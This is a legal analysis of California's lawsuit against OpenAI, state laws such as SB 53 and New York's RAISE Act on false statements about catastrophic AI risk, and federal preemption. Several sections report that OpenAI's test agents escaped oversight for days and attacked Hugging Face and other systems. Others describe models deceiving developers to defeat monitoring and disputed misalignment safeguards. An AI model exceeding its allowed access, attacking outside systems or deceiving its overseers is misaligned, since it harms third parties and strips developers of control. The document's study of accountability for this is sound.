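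A ChatGPT subscriber has a less obvious reason to care about tests on a model that nobody can buy, but California law helps the state here. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), which concerned locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.", the California Supreme Court recognized that buyers may care how or where a company makes a product even if it works just as well. A subscriber could similarly prefer a developer that tests its models responsibly. Evidence that some subscribers had seen OpenAI's assurances would still help California, since few people read a system card before using a chatbot.

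The people most exposed to a failed test may never have bought anything from OpenAI. The operator of a website or hospital network might have spent more on defenses had they known that a developer could lose track of its agents for days. Because that decision is not a purchase, it is harder to bring under the FTC's deception standard than under California's nuisance claim.

Bonta's office was also an audience for OpenAI's safety claims. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". The agreement was binding and required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to a Politico report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over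 the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Assurances about testing would have mattered to an official deciding whether to let the restructuring proceed. But breaking a commitment to the state is a different wrong from misleading consumers, and California would have to prove the breach from the terms of the agreement.

### The Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", as well as misleading advertising. Lawyers treat the three adjectives as separate branches, and the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that a practice can violate one branch without violating the others.

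**Fraudulent.** Under this branch, the state has to show that a statement or practice was likely to deceive members of the public. When the attorney general sues, he does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, that anyone relied on its assurances, or that anyone lost money. A sincere belief that the assurances were true would be no defense, as under the FTC Act.

California may have to prove more than the FTC, which can act against an objective claim merely because the company lacked evidence for it. Under the UCL, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the claim was false or misleading, as an appeals court held in *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003), a private suit over homeopathic remedies. Another California statute lets the attorney general demand the evidence behind certain advertising claims, but OpenAI could argue that a blog post about laboratory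 tests is not advertising.

Under the UCL's "unlawful" branch, the state can treat a violation of almost any other law as a violation of the UCL. A public nuisance would qualify. A breach of California's computer-access law, which the plaintiffs in the Hugging Face class action have invoked, might also qualify, but that law generally punishes people who knowingly access a system without permission. OpenAI would argue that no person at the company knew what the agents were doing. Bonta has already rejected the moral version of this argument, the notion that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). A court would still have to decide whose knowledge counts under the computer-access law.

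**Unfair.** California courts have never settled on one standard for unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Others look for a conflict with a specific public policy, and a few apply the FTC's injury standard. OpenAI can show that testing a model's hacking ability is useful, because a developer needs to know what the model can do before releasing it. But the only obvious benefit of leaving such a test unwatched is saving time and money. California's argument will be stronger if it attacks the poor monitoring and accepts the need for the tests.

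A judge will decide the UCL claims, because the California Supreme Court ruled in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury in these cases, even when the state seeks penalties. This probably helps OpenAI avoid an emotional verdict, but a judge may also be more willing to work through logs and monitoring records.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health, safety or the free use of property. It must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The traditional examples are physical, like a blocked road or a factory that pollutes the air. California argues that insecure AI testing is also a public nuisance because it endangers everyone who depends on internet-connected computers.

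California courts have extended nuisance law before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a ruling that companies were liable for nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay into a fund to remove the hazard, though they did not own the homes. California similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them anyway.

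The state has an easier causal argument than plaintiffs in some other nuisance cases. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected claims against opioid manufacturers because the local governments had not shown that misleading marketing led doctors to write improper prescriptions. In this case OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so the harm did not depend on the decisions of independent third parties like those doctors.

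The state will find it harder to prove an interference with the public at large, because Hugging Face is only one company. The state also cites attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information, and it fears much worse. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the feared targets include power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. OpenAI can reply that a possible attack on a power grid has not interfered with anyone. A court can stop a nuisance before it happens, but it will want evidence that the harm is likely. 80 incidents would support that only if a fair number of them threatened outsiders.

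### If the assurances were true

If the judge decides that OpenAI's assurances were accurate or too vague to create liability, the claims of fraudulent practice and misleading advertising would fail. The state could still argue that the testing was unfair, broke some other law, and created a nuisance. Those claims depend on what OpenAI did and the danger it created, so they don't require any public statement about its laboratory.

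Suppose OpenAI promised constant oversight but left its tests unwatched for weeks, and by luck no agent got out. The nuisance claim would be very weak, but the deception claim could succeed because the promise would still have misled customers about how the company worked. The state does not need an attack to prove that an assurance was false, although an attack helps to expose it.

The Preparedness Framework matters under both approaches. If California argues that OpenAI publicly promised continuous monitoring and did not provide it, the framework is the misleading statement. It is also evidence of poor safety practice if the argument is that OpenAI knew what adequate monitoring required and failed to do it. That second argument does not require anyone outside the company to have read the framework.

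California's allegation that OpenAI "stonewalled" its investigation depends on neither theory. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The usual remedy for an inadequate subpoena response is a court order to produce the documents. Withholding documents from investigators does not by itself show that OpenAI lied to consumers in the spring.

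### Why SB 53 is not in the caption

The complaint's caption lists only the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the Civil Code section on abating public nuisances. It does not list SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which seems like an obvious basis for this suit. SB 53 prohibits certain false statements about catastrophic risk, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The state could still use SB 53 through the UCL's unlawful branch, which does not require the caption to list the other law.

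California most likely left the ban out because its scope is narrow. By definition, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. To use the ban, California would have to connect a sentence about secure test environments to a risk of that size. Bonta's warnings about power grids suggest how he might try. Under the UCL, he can simply argue that the sentence misled people.

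The UCL also has no exception like SB 53's for reasonable statements made in good faith, and it lets a court order changes to a company's practices as well as impose penalties. It covers assurances made before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, although its four-year time limit probably excludes any made before November 2022. An administration that dislikes state AI legislation also has less reason to target a suit brought under an old, general law.

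KQED reported in July that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold because the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also reported that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That would explain why Bonta did not sue over a failure to report, but not why he made no false-statement claim. He could add one later if OpenAI's documents support it.

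### What California wants

The state seeks an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, civil penalties and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the unlawful practices. Barmann reports that the state also wants monetary damages, but the caption does not list them, and the UCL does not provide for them.

As in Florida, the total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Headwaters Wire reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control against both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted misleading communications instead, the total could be much higher. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading materials for pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation. California therefore has a financial reason to pursue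 the deception claim even if its case on dangerous testing is stronger.

Disgorgement is harder to calculate. An experimental model has no sales, so California would need to show how much money OpenAI made or saved by testing carelessly. The state might point to the cost of monitoring OpenAI did not buy, or to revenue from models it released sooner because of the shortcuts. Either figure would require a lot of guesswork.

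An injunction could change OpenAI's behavior more than a fine would. A court could order the company to keep test systems off the internet, have staff respond to alerts within a fixed time, or let an outside auditor inspect the logs. Such orders would be specific enough to enforce and would still allow testing. A judge may hesitate to ban testing because it is one way to find out whether a model is dangerous.

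### OpenAI's response and the problems of proof

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. On the day California sued, OpenAI also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to Mills (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*.

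The first argument is unlikely to get the case dismissed. A company cannot usually defend a misleading statement by showing that its competitors have the same problem. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Pusateri's remark may help California, because if every major lab knew that models could escape or misbehave, OpenAI had reason to be careful before promising that its own tests were secure.

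OpenAI's improvements matter more. They do not make an earlier statement true, but a judge may see less need for an injunction if the company has already fixed the problem. California would then have to show that the danger continues, and its best evidence is probably OpenAI's candid research on the difficulty of supervising capable models.

OpenAI can also argue that the public knew about the risk from the company's own warnings. California says OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and treats this as proof that it could foresee the attack on Hugging Face. But a customer would not learn from a general warning about AI cyberattacks that OpenAI might go days without noticing its own agents attacking someone.

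California's biggest difficulty is that OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief" and says it still lacks detailed information about all the incidents. To prove deception, it needs to compare each assurance with what OpenAI's monitoring was doing when the assurance was made. The most useful records would be test logs, alert records and messages between the safety staff and the people who wrote the public statements. OpenAI will probably object that some of this material would help attackers or competitors, and the judge may keep it under seal.

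Bonta repeated his allegations in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI may not have to answer the complaint or ask the court to dismiss it until mid-December or later.

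## State laws on false statements about catastrophic risk

California and New York have passed laws that forbid AI developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk, even when no customer is involved. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later.

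### What SB 53 prohibits

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Act, which prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The Act also prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The company is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

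The 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that define a catastrophic risk must come from an incident in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

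The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the Act excludes information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form. SB 53 therefore does not cover a false claim that ChatGPT protects teenagers, but it probably covers a false claim that a model cannot help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The text does not limit the ban to reassuring statements, so a developer that knowingly exaggerated its model's ability to build weapons could also violate it.

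The bans exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a spokesperson says that no model has disabled the company's monitoring, and sincerely believes it, but never asked the safety team. The statement was made in good faith but was probably not reasonable, so the exemption would not protect the company. If the company had competently searched its logs and missed one incident, it would have a good defense.

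The Act does not define "materially". A California court would be more likely to ask whether the truth would have mattered to someone judging the danger, such as a state official or outside researcher, than to use the consumer-law test of whether a claim would affect a purchase. That test makes little sense for a statute about mass casualties.

### What the Act adds to consumer law

To enforce SB 53, California does not have to show, as the FTC would, that a claim about catastrophic risk mattered to customers. It also does not have to identify a buyer, a sale or an advertisement, so the law's ban on false statements can apply to testimony to legislators or a private assurance to an official.

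The Act also requires large developers to make statements that others can check. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, and manages risks from models it uses internally. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third parties took part. It can do this in a system card.

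A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so investigators could later compare it with the published version.

A large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, for example by skipping an outside test it promised, even if nobody read the promise. General consumer law covers a broken safety pledge only if the pledge misled someone.

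### How the legislature narrowed the bill

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 lost much of its force before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million.

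For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is now about 0.2% of annual revenue. Under the earlier penalty and threshold, it would have been about 10%. The largest developers earn many times the threshold, so a single penalty would hardly affect their finances.

Lawmakers also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. That probably weakens the false-statement ban more than the smaller penalty does, because a penalty deters a company only if someone can discover the lie. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

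The Act makes whistleblower tips more likely by protecting employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, the developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or use a contract to stop them. Such an employee who knows that a system card misstates a test result could therefore report it with legal protection. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

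Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protection, which leaves a significant gap because a contractor may well have run the test in question.

Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The program may give his office more of the expertise it needs to question technical claims.

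SB 53 provides penalties only against large developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk still breaks the law, but the state would need another legal basis to punish it. The obvious one is the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), because SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under existing law.

### One false sentence under two laws

Penalties can also be much larger under the UCL than under SB 53. Suppose a large developer writes in a system card, "In our tests, the model gave no useful help toward a biological weapon." In fact, the model had given substantial help in those tests, and the people who wrote the card knew it. The sentence stays online for 90 days, and 1% of the developer's two million California subscribers read it.

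SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Act does not say how to count violations, so the calculation below assumes that each published sentence is one violation. The UCL allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It does not define a violation either, and judges have therefore counted violations in different ways.

In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people misled rather than the number of lies. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), an appeals court said that a newspaper advertisement was at least one violation, with more for the people who read it or responded to it. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), another appeals court upheld penalties that a judge had calculated by the day.

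| Law and method of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| SB 53, one statement | 1 | $1 million |
| UCL, one publication | 1 | $2,500 |
| UCL, each day online | 90 | $225,000 |
| UCL, each subscriber who read it | 20,000 | $50 million |
| UCL, every California subscriber | 2,000,000 | $5 billion |

The UCL's maximum penalty exceeds SB 53's once a court counts more than 400 violations. A judge would be very unlikely to award $5 billion, since 99% of these subscribers never saw the sentence. Case law better supports counting one violation per reader, although the state would need website records or other evidence to estimate the number of readers. The judge would also consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was and how much the company could pay.

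These figures exclude any separate penalty under California's false-advertising statute and assume that the state proves its UCL case. That may be difficult if the state has to show that a technical sentence was likely to deceive ordinary subscribers. A case under SB 53 is simpler but carries a smaller penalty. The state could plead both laws, because SB 53's duties are cumulative with those under other laws, but the developer would probably argue that the legislature chose the $1 million limit deliberately.

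### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended text, New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, copies California's two bans almost word for word, along with the computing and revenue thresholds and the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

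New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment cut these limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Private parties cannot sue under the Act.

The Act's penalty section covers a large developer that violates either ban. Davis Polk says the Act provides no enforcement against frontier developers for false statements about catastrophic risk, but that is correct only for developers below the revenue threshold.

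New York's law differs more in how it is administered. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will collect disclosure statements about each large developer's identity, ownership and contacts. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer leaves false information in its statement uncorrected. This rule is much narrower than the ban on misleading statements about risk, but the office can apply it after a hearing without first going to court. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

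Other states may pass similar laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that Illinois had also advanced frontier safety legislation (Lehane, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026). Whether federal policy can displace such laws is disputed.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

No court appears to have found a breach of SB 53, and California's November suit against OpenAI does not list the Act in its caption. The most detailed public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the Act taking effect.

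On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required special safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

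OpenAI denied any violation and told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

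Parts of the system card also support the critics. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's activity only afterward, would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that the disputed rule concerns. If the framework did require those safeguards, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

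OpenAI is accused mainly of breaking its framework, not of lying. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, and a judge would have to decide what the framework required. The exemption could still protect OpenAI's public claim that it had complied. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation of the framework on the day of the release, which is good evidence that it was sincere, but a court would also ask whether the interpretation was reasonable.

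The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of September, the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) still described the violation as something others had claimed. It also reported that OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the framework still lacked the clarification promised in the system card.

In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI released its Grok Code Fast 1 model in violation of its new safety policy, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. A large developer that did the same today could face a penalty.

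### Whether the law rewards silence

A company that says less about its models has fewer statements for the state to challenge. If SB 53 prohibited only false statements, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to stop publishing safety research and cut its system cards to a few harmless sentences.

The disclosure duties weaken this objection. A large developer that fails to publish its framework or the required risk summaries faces the same $1 million maximum as one that publishes a false statement. It also cannot safely leave a bad result out of a summary, because the Act requires the results and an incomplete summary may be misleading. The good-faith exemption also weakens the objection, because researchers who test a model competently and report a low risk do not break the law if someone later finds a problem they could not reasonably have anticipated.

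The Act does not say how detailed a summary must be, and the developer chooses what its framework promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to match California and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The company said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements."

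The coalition Not For Private Gain calls the new document a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and testing its safeguards, whereas the new document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The coalition also says the new document omits the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches critical capabilities.

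This supports part of the silence objection, but the main cause is probably the duty to follow the framework, not the ban on false statements. A developer can reduce its exposure by putting modest promises in the legally required document and ambitious ones elsewhere, but it still cannot lie about the ambitious ones. If OpenAI falsely said it was following the Preparedness Framework, the first ban would cover that statement because it concerns how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

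California law gives developers more room to stay silent about incidents. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. Most categories of critical safety incident also require death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED concluded that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could tell how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

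KQED's account of the reporting duty omits a category that does not require harm. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to defeat their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit such deception, so it may not cover a test of hacking ability like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. California officials still judged that the incident fell below the reporting threshold. To treat it as reportable under this category, the state would have had to show both the deception and the increased risk.

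In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Mandatory monitoring would make it harder for a developer to stay ignorant of an incident, but the public would learn more only if the law also required developers to publish their findings.

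The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why developers may still volunteer less information. OpenAI's critics could use its admissions about weak autonomy tests and inadequate monitoring against it, even though SB 53 did not clearly require that much detail. New York's law partly addresses this problem by requiring frameworks to describe a developer's practices "in detail" and by letting the new state office consider additional publication requirements without another statute.

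## Whether federal policy can override state action

A valid federal law could preempt, or displace, the state laws on catastrophic risk and the state suits against OpenAI, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. The Trump administration wants to preempt many state AI laws, but Congress has not passed a statute that would do so. The administration has so far relied mainly on an executive order, a proposed policy statement and a few court filings.

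### How federal law displaces state law

Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law. If Congress barred states from regulating how developers test and describe frontier models, New York could no longer enforce most of the RAISE Act.

Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both a federal law and a state law. It would apply, for example, if a federal law forbade warning labels on chatbot answers and a state law required them. The Supreme Court found such a conflict in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), because state law required makers of generic drugs to strengthen their labels and federal rules stopped them from doing so on their own.

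Obstacle preemption covers state laws that a company could obey but that would frustrate Congress's goals. If Congress promised developers confidentiality so that they would report AI incidents candidly, a state law forcing them to publish the same reports could be an obstacle. Lawyers often classify obstacle preemption as a second form of conflict preemption.

Congress can also displace state law across a whole field, such as nuclear safety. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* points out that the FTC Act does not occupy the field of consumer protection or expressly preempt state law. Courts also generally presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law in areas the states have traditionally governed, such as consumer protection.

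### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces. It gave several agencies separate jobs:

- The attorney general had to set up a team of government lawyers, the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to fight state AI laws in court, as Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) explains. She did so on January 9.
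- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and flag them to the Task Force by March 11. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Colorado's AI law was the only one the order named.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
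- The FTC had 90 days to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

The order also asked White House advisers to draft preemption legislation, which would have been unnecessary if the order could displace state law. An executive order tells federal officials what to do, and it counts as one of the "laws" in the Supremacy Clause only if the president is using a power that Congress or the Constitution gave him. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* therefore concludes that creating the Task Force did not change any company's obligations. Commerce first has to refer a state law to the Task Force, and government lawyers then have to persuade a judge to block it.

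A federal agency can preempt state law with a binding regulation if Congress gave it the power, but a policy statement only announces how the agency reads a statute. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls it the least binding form of agency guidance. The Food and Drug Administration once declared, in the introduction to a regulation, that federal labeling rules preempted certain state injury suits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight and upheld a patient's award for the loss of her arm.

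### What the FTC proposed

The FTC published its proposal on July 1, 2026, more than three months late. Its premise is that AI companies have promised users, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to achieve what the user asks for and expects, within technical and resource limits. A person who asks a factual question therefore expects the system to aim for an accurate answer.

A company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal gives users a different product from the one it described. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC's example of a developer that covertly distorts factual answers to correct what it considers "historical injustices". The FTC would treat this as deception even if no individual answer contained a claim about how the company had trained the model.

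Colorado's law is the main example of a state mandate. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and the model's developer fears that Colorado will hold it liable if the rankings disadvantage one racial group. The developer adjusts the model to reduce the disparity but tells the employer only that the model finds the best candidates. Under the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived the employer, and wanting to comply with Colorado law is no defense.

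Disclosure could cure the problem, but the company would have to tell users, clearly and repeatedly, that it designed the system to put certain objectives ahead of theirs, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). A sentence buried in the terms of service or a one-time notice that later advertising contradicts may not be enough. Arnold & Porter's lawyers could not tell whether a general statement that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would suffice.

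The proposal targets ideology, but its premise could also cover safety measures. A chatbot that openly refuses to explain how to grow a virus hides nothing, but one that deliberately gives a biologist a worse answer without saying so comes closer to the undisclosed steering the FTC describes. A developer that uses such a safeguard would be legally safer disclosing that it exists, even if it keeps the triggers secret.

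The FTC concedes that its statute does not expressly displace state law, but argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with the purpose of Section 5. In its announcement, the FTC described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme," so the agency still has to identify a conflict. Colorado's original law required measures against algorithmic discrimination. It did not expressly require biased answers, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes. Colorado replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, weeks before the original was due to take effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The FTC thinks the replacement raises similar concerns.

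The commissioners voted 2–0 to request comments on the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the comment period closed on July 31. Ferguson said the comments would help the agency formulate "a final policy". The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have adopted, changed or withdrawn it since.

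### The case for one national standard

A developer usually trains one model and sells it in every state. If California requires a change that is expensive to make for one state alone, people in Ohio will get the California version even though they didn't vote for anyone who wrote the rule. The FTC makes a similar argument, warning of certain states imposing their policies on the rest of the country. *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general's memo creating the Justice Department's Task Force, adds that 50 different regimes are especially hard on start-ups, which cannot spread the legal costs over many customers.

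These arguments are serious against a state rule that changes how a model works, but weaker against the existing bans on false statements about catastrophic risk. The two states' bans are nearly identical and penalize only large developers, not start-ups. Developers also don't need a different system card for each state, since a truthful one is truthful in all of them. The arguments would be stronger if other states adopted different definitions or required different reports about the same incident.

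Even some supporters of a federal standard would treat laws like SB 53 differently from Colorado's. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group aligned with Trump, argues that a federal framework should distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from what it calls "ideological mandates".

### ICLE's reply

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), which is critical of much AI regulation, agrees that a uniform federal policy may serve consumers better than a patchwork of state laws. But it conceded to the FTC that it knew of no relevant state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both that law and the FTC Act.

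The FTC's own remedy supports ICLE's point. If a company can avoid deception by disclosing how it steers its model, it can comply with both the state law and Section 5. A true conflict would require something like a state law that ordered the steering and prohibited disclosing it. The FTC predicts that a company might hide the steering to conceal a loss of accuracy, but that would be the company's choice.

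ICLE thinks obstacle preemption fits even less well. Section 5 is a broad prohibition that agencies and courts apply case by case, and it has coexisted with state consumer laws for decades. In *California v. ARC America* (1989), the Supreme Court let states offer antitrust remedies that federal law did not. The FTC relies on *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), but that case concerned the Natural Gas Act, under which federal regulators ran a comprehensive scheme for the industry, and no comparable federal scheme exists for AI.

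Other groups that view state regulation more favorably reached the same conclusion. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) told the FTC that obeying a state law against AI harms is not deceptive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups argued in a joint comment (EFF, 2026) that the agency cannot preempt laws that Congress has left in place. They also raised free-speech objections.

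The FTC could improve its argument by relying less on impossibility. As Arnold & Porter's lawyers suggest, it might argue that a law like Colorado's pushes developers to alter outputs in ways they cannot easily explain to users, making deception more likely. To accept this argument, a court would have to strike down a state law because of how some companies might respond to it, and a statute as general as Section 5 would be weak support for doing so.

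### SB 53 or an ordinary consumer suit

SB 53's ban on false statements easily passes the impossibility test, because a developer can obey both it and Section 5 by telling the truth. Unlike Section 5, SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. But California does not require anyone to make such statements, so a developer can comply with both laws by not making them.

The FTC's proposal does not cover SB 53 either, because it concerns state laws that lead a company to change a model's answers, while SB 53's ban concerns what the company says about the model. Anyone arguing obstacle preemption would have to identify a federal purpose that honest statements about catastrophic risk frustrate, and Section 5 has no such purpose.

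Federal policy is even less likely to override a consumer-protection suit like Florida's. Florida modeled its deception test on the FTC's, and Congress has long allowed state and federal consumer laws to operate together. Section 5 of the FTC Act does not prevent Florida from proving that OpenAI misled parents about teen safety, or from seeking penalties that the FTC could not seek.

SB 53 is more vulnerable to federal preemption than general consumer-protection laws, mainly because of what Congress or a federal agency might do next. Because SB 53 regulates AI developers, any federal statute that displaced state regulation of frontier models would probably cover it, but could easily leave general consumer-protection laws alone. The FCC proceeding could also threaten SB 53's disclosure duties, but the FCC regulates communications and would need to find a statute that gives it power over AI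 developers.

If SB 53 were overridden, California could probably no longer use a violation of it to support a claim under the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law. It could still argue that the developer's statement misled the public, because that claim does not depend on SB 53.

However, Congress can preempt general consumer laws. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" airline prices, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Act prevented state attorneys general from using ordinary consumer-protection laws against allegedly deceptive fare advertisements. If Congress preempted every state law "relating to" frontier AI, OpenAI would cite *Morales* in Florida.

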